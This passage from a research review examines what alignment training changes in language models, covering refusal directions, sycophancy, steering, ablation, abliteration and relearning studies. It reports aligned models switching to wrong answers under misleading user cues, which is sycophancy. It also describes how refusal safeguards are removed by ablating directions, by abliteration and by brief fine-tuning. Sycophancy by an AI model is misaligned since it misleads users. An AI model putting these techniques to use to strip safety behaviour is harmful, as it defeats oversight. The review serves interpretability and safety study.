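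Both of those models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have contained chatbot conversations. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen models, describes pretraining data that includes instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was pretrained on data from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own refusal direction often made it refuse differently, by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A model can therefore learn to refuse without chatbot text, though it may need such text to refuse the way a chatbot does.

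*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, before any fine-tuning. When a recent base model refuses, the behavior may therefore come from ordinary human writing, other assistants' outputs, or a developer's deliberate choice of data. It is a base-model behavior in the usual sense only if it comes from ordinary human writing.

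Du and colleagues found much less continuity in refusal directions than in truth directions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the finished assistant refused 98%, and the two models' refusal directions had a very low cosine similarity. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the assistant's own direction made it refuse 100%. Some continuity remains, since the base direction produced an 85% refusal rate in a version of the model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

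Refusal directions transfer well from aligned models to base models but poorly the other way. One explanation is that base models can already produce a refusal, while alignment training builds a new signal for when to do so. Another is that the direction taken from a base model is not a refusal direction. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in a model that refuses only a fifth of the harmful ones, much of the difference may reflect the topic rather than refusal.

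### Old features in new roles

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly affects when a model's existing features activate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then used them to reconstruct the chat versions' activations. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased the reconstruction error by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the kind of text rather than from alignment training.

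This could simply mean that the two models have nearly identical activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the activations clearly differed, about 13–17% of the total. The base dictionary still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat model, but with different features. At most half of the features active in either model were active in both.

They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base and chat versions separately, they ranked features by how much more they activated on harmful than on harmless instructions. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features largely controlled its refusals, while one built from the base model's 64 features mostly failed. The base model's dictionary contains all of these features, but most of those that matter for refusal do not respond especially to harmful requests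 in the base model.

The reconstruction also doesn't rule out that alignment training added something new. The direction built from the chat model's features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the true direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). A better selection of features might raise that share. But a dictionary learned from a base model has no entry for a concept the base model lacked, so any such concept would appear only as reconstruction error.

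A crosscoder avoids this limitation by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied the method to the same pair of Gemma models. Earlier work had found many features that seemed to exist only in chat models. Minder and colleagues show that when they trained a crosscoder the earlier way, most of the apparently chat-only features they found were artifacts of the training method. With a better training method, they still found a set of convincing chat-only features. Some respond to particular grounds for refusal, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences.

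These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, then added the features. For the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half. About 40% of the chat-only features activated mainly on the chat template's markers, which may help explain why removing the template changes a model's responses so much.

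Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that now activates in other situations, so their results do not contradict those of Galichin and colleagues. Both studies find that the chat model responds to harmful requests in a way the base model does not, but neither establishes whether the parts involved are new.

### Sycophancy and other responses to misleading cues

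*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) offers the clearest case of a behavior that most base models lack. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Other cues include an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply in which the model had already chosen wrongly. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

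| Model family | Switches by base model | Switches by aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Part of the difference may arise because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to abandon. But even on questions the model could answer, OLMo-2 abandoned its correct answer 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's internal directions for these biases already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the finished assistant, so most of the change came before preference tuning.

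Qwen is the exception. As with the refusal results, the likely reason is that its developers used aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but could not test it.

A base model might still represent the cues internally without changing its answers. Most base models switched answers too rarely to study directly, so Gupta and colleagues used the aligned models' results. They gave each base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations distinguished the questions on which the aligned model had switched from those on which it had kept its answer. As a control, they repeated the test with the cues removed, since the two sets of questions might differ in difficulty.

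AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the four families other than Qwen, the cues improved the base models' AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the control. The directions found in the base models had average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10 with the aligned models' directions. In the aligned models, the directions affected answers. Subtracting them corrected 7–20% of the switched answers, while subtracting a random direction corrected fewer than 5%.

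The low cosine similarities are not independent evidence, because a direction estimated from a weak signal is mostly noise and so will match little else. The borrowed labels also limit the test, because a base model might be swayed on different questions from the aligned model, and this method would miss a direction that reflected the base model's own lapses. All answers were single letters without reasoning. In a pilot test with reasoning, the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to the ones reported.

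The scores also differ by cue. When the user openly suggested an answer, the base models' activations scored 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the control and 0.83 in the aligned models. For the other five cues with comparable data, the base models averaged 0.54, barely above the control's 0.52, while the aligned models averaged 0.73. The base models' activations thus show a trace of sycophancy in the narrow sense, even though the models rarely act on it. The responses to the other cues look much more like products of alignment training.

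The experiment only tested a model answering exam questions. A base model continuing a conversation between a flatterer and a friend might agree with everything, since pretraining text contains plenty of flattery. Alignment training seems to have created a habit of giving in to cues while acting as an assistant, but the ability to write agreeable text may already come from pretraining.

### Small updates and large effects

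Lee and colleagues found that alignment training hardly changed the weights, but the size of the update is not enough to determine whether the training is superficial.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after different stages of training. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, within a small tolerance. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the preference and reinforcement learning runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same models.

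Lee and colleagues guessed that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that such penalties had little effect on how many parameters changed. They think the main factor is whether the training text resembles what the model already writes, because such text requires little adjustment. This fits the GPT-2 experiment, in which the model had written both texts in every pair. It may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning on other models' outputs removed so much of Olmo 3's diversity, though nobody has tested that link.

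The few changed parameters were spread across nearly every part of every layer. The updates were also almost full-rank, meaning that they altered each layer's computation in nearly as many independent directions as possible. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) found a narrower effect in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. When Chaudhury copied activations from the aligned version into the base model, one layer at a time, the effect on preferences was concentrated in the middle layers, and four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of it at one of those layers. The evidence is thin because the study used one small model and 80 pairs of responses. Both findings can be true, since many scattered changes to the weights can push the activations the same way, as they did in GPT-2.

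The weaker parts of an update may matter too. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits preference-tuning updates into their strongest directions and a remainder. The strongest directions alone produced most of the visible change in behavior, and the remainder alone produced almost none. Yet models that could learn only along the strongest directions did not match full training, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems. These updates were low-rank add-ons to a frozen model, so we can infer little from their structure about how concentrated an unrestricted update would be.

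A tiny change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 input weights of size 0.1 with random signs, and the activations it reads are all of size 1. The neuron's input then typically has a magnitude of about 3.2. If training moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the input, the input increases by about 1, nearly a third of its typical magnitude, while the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is still 0.99995. Such changes across thousands of neurons and dozens of layers could build a new behavior or disable an old one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone, which left 86% of its base model's parameters unchanged.

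Conversely, a large update can leave much of a model's internal workings intact. Mukherjee and colleagues included Tulu 3 8B in their analysis, and Du and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version of that model still stored facts in the same places as its base model and had nearly the same truth direction.

The functions of a model's parts are therefore a better guide to what it inherited than how far its weights moved. By that standard, factual knowledge, the distinction between true and false, and the vectors behind toxic language look inherited, and training mainly changes how much they influence the output. The ability to refuse is at least partly inherited, but much of the response to harmful requests looks new. The tendency to follow misleading cues also looks mostly new, although base models show a trace of sycophancy. None of these studies found that alignment training had destroyed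 the mechanism behind a lost behavior, but only the two on toxicity examined a behavior that training was meant to remove.

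## Steering and ablation experiments

If alignment training leaves the mechanism behind a lost behavior intact, changing the activations that suppress the behavior should restore it. Researchers test this by adding to a model's activations, or removing parts of them, as it generates text.

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. If a behavior then appears, the vector is sufficient to cause it in that model at that strength. Ablation removes a component, usually the part of the activations that lies along one direction. If a behavior then stops, the model needed that component to produce it. If the behavior continues, the component may be irrelevant, or other parts of the model may serve the same function.

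Ablation tests what knowledge a model retains better than steering does. A steering vector carries information from the examples used to build it, and strong steering can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. Ablating one direction removes a single component from an activation with several thousand dimensions and adds no facts, so a correct answer that appears afterward must come from knowledge already in the model. A wrong or strange answer is harder to interpret, because the ablation may have damaged the model.

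### The directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controlled refusal in aligned models, since removing it suppressed refusals and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, call this account incomplete. They computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only about 0.4 to 0.6.

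Adding almost any of these directions made the three tested models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. One taken from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and one taken from questions that treat the model as a person led to reminders that it isn't human. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of vague or unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a larger number of specialized ones.

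Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing random directions weakened refusal in the smallest Qwen 3 model but left it unchanged in the larger ones, where refusal occupies several directions. If removing one direction does not restore a suppressed behavior, the behavior may therefore still be present, suppressed by the other directions.

Refusing is also separate from recognizing harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models that had stopped refusing could still represent a request as harmful. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traced the link between recognition and refusal in three small models. In each, a component in the middle layers starts the refusal and later components strengthen it.

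When a model answers a request after steering or ablation removes its refusals, the answer shows what knowledge survived alignment training. But the model may still not be behaving like the base model, which might have refused the same request or continued it with more questions.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

The comparison is more direct for political opinion, because one researcher steered a base model and its aligned version in the same way. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, first looked for a representation of party allegiance in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe trained on its activations separated the parties much better, with an AUROC of 0.935 on held-out tweets. The probe's weights define the partisan direction.

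In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and aligned versions and scored their activations along this direction. The base model often took a side. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, and wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be a disaster. The aligned model described both neutrally. Its scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, while the base model's ranged from −0.50 to 1.25.

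The narrower range is weaker evidence than the change in the text. Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. The aligned model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam traces most of this offset to the tweets used in the analysis, and much of the rest to a feature for formal, list-like writing. The aligned model's habit of restating the sentences suggests that it received them inside a chat template. If so, the template's shared ending could also have made its scores more alike.

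A sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets yielded five features that Tam identified as political, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. None was active in the aligned model on any of the 84 prompts, and they were rarely active in the base model. There, the Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and the advocacy feature was active on six prompts, including ones about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

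The steering results are more informative. When Tam added the Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", and when Tam added a feature for progressive advocacy, it called them a moral imperative. The aligned model described the programs neutrally in both cases. Averaged over 12 prompts, the strongest steering with the Biden feature moved the aligned model's partisan score by 1.46, more than three times its full normal range, yet the model's text stayed balanced. Both models gave much the same advice about cooking steak regardless of steering. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output.

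Adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount in any model. Tam interprets the equal shifts in both models' scores under steering as a sign that the aligned model's representations still respond, but these shifts are not evidence about either model. The better evidence that the base model had the partisan structure is that steering changed its text in the expected direction.

The connection also can't be completely cut, because *The Amplifying Mirror* had already shown that the aligned model can give partisan answers. Tam steered it along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts. Pushing one way made it praise Medicare for All as more equitable, and pushing the other way made it call the plan a nightmare for taxpayers. At equal strength, steering along the whole direction moves the partisan score more than eight times as far as steering with either of the two political features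 tested. The aligned model may therefore need a larger or broader push than the base model.

These effects could be large but were hard to predict. The leftward and rightward pushes both produced text against repealing Obamacare, and the rightward push made the model call an expansion of the Supreme Court a power grab by Trump. Removing the direction produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative sentence about Medicare for All. The steered model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and commentators, usually from the appropriate political camp. This suggests the model had learned which camp these people belong to, but the quotations came from the steering rather than from memorized text.

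Steering is often unpredictable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a vector's success did not depend on how widely it separated the examples used to build it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for earlier reports of vectors that push a model the wrong way.

A single model with 8 billion parameters is enough to show that the ability to produce partisan writing can survive alignment training, but not that alignment training usually preserves it. Tam notes that Llama 3.1's developers used no reinforcement learning and that other methods may leave a different structure.

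### Censored knowledge, hidden or damaged

Models' answers about politically censored subjects can be checked against known facts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked aligned models about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In four models, Frank removed a direction that distinguishes sensitive questions from ordinary ones. If alignment training had only hidden the facts, removing this direction should lead the models to answer accurately.

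Frank reports that refusals stopped in all four models, but their initial refusal rates differed widely. Qwen3-8B had refused 23.6% of the questions, GLM-4-9B 10.4%, Phi-4-mini 6.3% and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 4.2%. The result also depended on the prompts used to define the direction. A direction built from a wider range of topics reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only to about 18%.

The table shows what the answers contained, according to human raters. Frank gives combined figures for GLM, DeepSeek and Phi.

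| Type of answer | GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, before | GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, after | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Fabricated or off topic | 15.6% | 12.5% | 72% |

The results support a more modest claim than Frank's conclusion that removing the direction lets the first three models answer correctly. Each percentage comes from 32 answers, so the rise in accuracy amounts to two answers. The intervention did little harm, but the models' answers were already mostly factual, so there were few suppressed facts to recover.

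After ablation, Qwen3-8B described the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, or Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. It gave a wrong date in 20%, and another 19% were incoherent. According to Frank, this model's signal for political sensitivity also carries information about the topic, so removing the signal removes that information too.

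Those fabrications do not show that alignment training erased the facts, because the intervention itself may have damaged them or blocked access to them. It was also harsher than plain removal, since at the strengths Frank tested on Qwen3-8B, it reversed the component and usually enlarged it. When Frank suppressed a different direction, related to safety refusals, in the same model, the answers never named the wrong event. But none was fully accurate, and most were refusals, evasions or incoherent text. Neither experiment establishes how much Qwen3-8B knows.

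The study's clearest case of hidden knowledge appeared without any intervention. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the developer of GLM-4, answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English. In Chinese, it refused 18.8% of questions on the same subjects, including Tiananmen. The model plainly had the knowledge, but whether it used it depended on the language of the question.

Frank also shows why a successful probe would not have been enough. Probes separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones with perfect accuracy on the training examples, but they did equally well at separating food from technology and at fitting randomly assigned labels. With 48 examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can fit almost any grouping. Accuracy on categories left out of training is more meaningful, and it was still between 93.8% and 100% at each model's best layer.

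### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

Publishers of "uncensored" models often remove refusal permanently, a change known as abliteration. If the change only uncovered what refusal had hidden, it should make no difference on tasks that models never refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with stock-market forecasts. Two aligned models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated version of each predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each of the four models made every prediction five times, for 21,600 decisions in total, and the aligned models never refused.

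The abliterated versions nevertheless predicted a rise more often on identical evidence, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The gap appeared in both rising and falling markets, so it wasn't just a response to a good year. Both versions also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

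Fafuła calls these changes collateral damage because the models had refused none of the forecasts, so refusal could not have been hiding an opinion. Fafuła also argues that if abliteration worked by lifting inhibitions, it should have made both models more confident.

Neither reason fully rules out release. The direction that drives refusal may also make a model generally cautious, so removing it could uncover a more optimistic tendency even when there is nothing to refuse. Release could also change each family differently, because the two base models may have differed in confidence before alignment training. Gemma's average change is very small, although the share of its decisions with confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. Forecasts from the two base models would help test for release, but the study compares only aligned models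 with their abliterated versions.

Either way, the experiment shows that a change in a model's behavior after refusal is removed can be unrelated to what refusal was hiding. It covers one task, in Polish, and the same publisher made both abliterated models.

Other side effects are just as ambiguous. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration hardly changed scores on most standard benchmarks but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 7.1 points. The drop could reflect damage to the model or the return of a base model's habit of repeating what people often write. The share of summaries flagged as sanitized fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, which looks more like suppressed base-model behavior returning. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites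 evidence that even steering for harmless purposes can make text less fluent and interfere with refusal.

### Steering for variety

Researchers have also used steering against mode collapse. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, asked six aligned models to name words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Activation steering reduced the ten words' share to 18.9%. The paper's own method, which strengthens weights that matter more for creative prompts than for ordinary ones, reduced it to 15.3%. The entropy of the word choices rose by 0.40 with activation steering and 0.59 with the new method, equivalent to about 1.5 and 1.8 times as many effectively different words.

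The gains were smaller for longer answers. When the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, activation steering made each model's answers 6.6% less similar to one another, and the new method made them 2.4% less similar. For game-show challenges, activation steering reduced similarity by 3.0% and the new method by 5.5%. In ratings by 720 people, the new method made answers more original on both tasks. Activation steering, which Schapiro and colleagues had built from the word task, did not reliably improve originality.

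The new method increased variety but lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge exam by 3.1 percentage points. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in two aligned models. Steering toward inventive stories made the stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, and steering the other way had the opposite effect on both. The direction for creativity had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with a direction for wrong answers.

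Neither study measured the base models' variety, so the results do not show how much of it came back. Karouzos and colleagues found that some of what alignment training removes is error, so steering may restore some of it along with useful variety.

### What a convincing experiment needs

Removing random directions helps measure how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Frank removed random directions, along with directions for sentiment and formality. In Qwen3-8B, none of these changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 percentage points, which is small compared with the original rate of 23.6%. The same control is useless for Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, because its largest effects there were 8.3 and 4.2 points, at least as large as the change from eliminating every refusal.

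A single unrelated direction is a weaker control than many random ones. Glazer and colleagues compared their creativity direction with one for positive and negative sentiment, but the two were related, with a cosine similarity of −0.46 in Qwen2.5. In a better control, they removed 200 random components one at a time. Several of the components most important for creativity improved factual accuracy far more when removed than the random ones did.

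An experiment on refusal also needs tasks unrelated to refusal, because changes on those tasks suggest side effects. The original and abliterated models must match in everything except the ablation. Fafuła discarded a full set of Gemma results after discovering that the abliterated model's outdated chat template had garbled its instructions. The number of prompts matters too. In Frank's survey of censorship in 46 models, one model's apparent bias fell from 88 percentage points with 8 prompts to 9 with 32.

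The true base model is the control these experiments most often lack. Researchers need both its ordinary answers and its answers under the same intervention, to see what the intervention does by itself. Tam had both, but didn't steer either model along random directions. A base model's opinions vary widely from one completion to the next, so steering it equally hard in any direction might have produced some of its swings between political slants.

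## Retraining aligned models, and models that never learned the behavior

Unlike steering and ablation, which change a model only while it runs, further training changes its weights. The amount of further training it takes to bring back a lost behavior is a rough measure of how much of the behavior was left. This measure requires a control model that never learned the behavior, and several groups have built one, or a close approximation, by changing the pretraining text.

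### Relearning speed as evidence

If an aligned model starts insulting people again after retraining on 50 examples, while a similar model that never learned to insult anyone needs 5,000, the aligned model must have kept most of what the behavior requires. If both need only 50, the quick relearning shows only that insults are easy to learn. For a fair test, both models should insult people equally often before retraining and train on the same examples. They should also have similar general ability, because a more capable model learns most things faster.

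Retraining a model on unrelated text provides stronger evidence, because if a fact returns, the model can't have learned it from text that doesn't contain it.

Relearning can also be fast for behaviors that came from fine-tuning. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models toward a behavior, then away from it, then toward it again. They started the last stage from checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the original level. The longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned the behavior in the last. This was true of safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

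Models with the same outputs can therefore still differ because of their earlier training. Part of the speed may arise because a model that trains longer on positive reviews also learns more about film reviews in general. But the experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, and it shows that alignment training can itself have a lasting effect on a model, even after the change in its outputs is gone.

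Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a surviving trace of refusal in aligned models that had begun to answer harmful requests after further training on harmless data. The internal signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Supplying the opening of a refusal also halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. This halving is weaker evidence that alignment survived, because Qi and colleagues got much larger reductions the same way in base models, which had no alignment training.

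### Elasticity as a theory of compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024, revised 2025) proposes that aligned models tend to move back toward their pretraining distribution under further training. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into two effects. "Resistance" is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and "rebound" is an aligned model's quick return toward that distribution when it is trained in the opposite direction.

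Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An efficient code gives short labels to probable texts and long labels to improbable ones, so a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training raises the probability of the training text, which shortens its code. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it gets the best overall compression of several datasets by favoring the largest.

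The main theorem involves three datasets: a large one that stands for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment and a very small one for some later training. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and l the size of the new data divided by that of the alignment data. Let g₁ and g₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. When k is very large and l very small,

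dg₂/dl = Θ(k · dg₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". A little new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion of alignment text, k is 1,000. If the new data shifts the measure for pretraining by 0.0001, it shifts the measure for alignment by about 0.1, before multiplying by the constant factor. In the proof, that factor is 1/α², where α describes how evenly each dataset spreads its probability over different texts. The proof assumes that α is large, and if α is 10, the factor reduces the ratio of 1,000 to 10.

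Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. Pulling them stretches the stiff spring less than the soft one, and stiffness times stretch is the same for both. A dataset's size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to stretch.

The theorem depends on assumptions that real training does not meet. It assumes that every dataset follows a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few texts are very probable and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. Assistant answers are much more alike than web pages, so the two are unlikely to have the same parameters.

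The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, but developers train on them one after another. The order matters in practice. If a dataset's influence depended only on its size, a billion tokens of alignment data could hardly turn a model pretrained on a trillion tokens into an assistant.

Even the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper defines its normalized measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it then interprets a lower value as better. Under the stated definition, the theorem implies that the new data improves the model's fit to both datasets. The new data is also independent of the other two datasets, so nothing in the setup makes it push the model toward pretraining in particular.

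The spring analogy has a similar weakness. A stretched spring returns on its own when released, but a model's weights change only with further training, and the new examples partly determine how they change. At most, the theorem shows that what a model learned from a small dataset is more fragile than what it learned from a large one.

### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on each of three datasets, which covered general instructions, truthful answers and safety. They saved a checkpoint after each third of training, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged from negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229).

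The consistency of these results has a simpler explanation than resistance. A later checkpoint has already been trained on everything the earlier one was, so the earlier one's outputs should resemble what it has learned. The earlier checkpoint has no such advantage with the later one's outputs. All the checkpoints had also been through some fine-tuning, so the experiment did not measure how easily a model returns to the base model itself.

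The rebound experiments used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B. In one, Ji and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews initially scored higher for positive writing, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. Training on safe and then unsafe conversations produced the same pattern.

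The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama (up to 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity grows with model size and pretraining data. But larger and longer-trained models usually learn new material faster, so they might pick up negative reviews faster even without any pull toward pretraining.

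The leveling off is ambiguous too. Ji and colleagues attribute it to resistance near the pretraining distribution, but learning usually slows as a model approaches its target, which here was negative reviews. When they trained on negative reviews first, the models also rebounded. This fits elasticity if the base model lies between the two extremes, but it also fits the simpler idea that recent training is easy to overwrite.

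The hardest result to explain that way is the crossover, in which models with more positive training ended up lower. Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve the pretraining data. Let a be the probability that a model's response will be aligned. Let P be the probabilities of the next token in responses that turn out aligned, and Q the same for responses that do not. In the simplest version of their theory, further training on any data adds a term

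rebound = −a · Σ P(i)² + (1 − a) · Σ Q(i)²

A negative value means a push away from alignment. The sum of squares is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten. Suppose a is 0.9 and the non-aligned responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound is −0.08 if the aligned responses are also spread evenly over ten, and −0.89, about eleven times as strong, if they all start with the same token. A second term, which depends on the new training data, can strengthen or reverse this push.

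On this account, an aligned model's alignment is fragile because its outputs are narrow. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on four sets of safe answers, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. The models started with equal safety rates, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster when trained on new data, even when that data was unrelated to safety. The formula also predicts that misaligned models are unstable, and a few steps of ordinary training did remove most of the misbehavior from models that had learned it through fine-tuning.

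The theory is a first-order approximation for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the researchers tested its predictions without measuring the two terms directly. They argue that elasticity describes a pull toward pretraining but can't explain why models with equal scores relearn at different speeds depending on their earlier fine-tuning.

A more direct test is to train an aligned model on harmless text and measure its distance from its base model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples at a time, comparing examples that called for large changes to the weights with examples that called for moderate ones. Training on the large-change examples left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its base model than training on the moderate ones did (a KL divergence of 0.14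 versus 0.18) and farther from the aligned model (0.25 versus 0.17). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

Some harmless data therefore leaves a model closer to its base model than other data does, but learning to be brief could explain this without any built-in pull. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large effects mostly had very short answers, which clash with an assistant's long ones. Base models also tend to give short answers, as in the comparison by Lake and colleagues. The changes to the weights pointed back toward the base model only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41 in parts of the last layer and no effect in the middle layers.

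### Two quick reversals

Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model can lose most of its safety within a few steps of further training. In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris released gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with a small update that makes the assistant continue text like a base model.

Morris's model may be a recovery of the original base model or a new imitation of one. The update was too small to have taught the model English or most of what it knows about the world, which suggests that this knowledge was recovered. But a small update could still produce a new output distribution, because how often a model follows a question with an answer, a joke or another question depends on a few broad tendencies. The update could have made these resemble web text in general without matching OpenAI's original model.

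OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only in its aligned form, so outsiders can't compare an updated version with the original base model. They could make that comparison by applying the same kind of update to Olmo 3, whose base model is public. If the updated assistant matched its own base model more closely than it matched other base models, that would be good evidence that the update had recovered the original model's behavior.

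### Models that never learned the facts

A model pretrained on filtered data provides the control that aligned models lack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. They tested the models with questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

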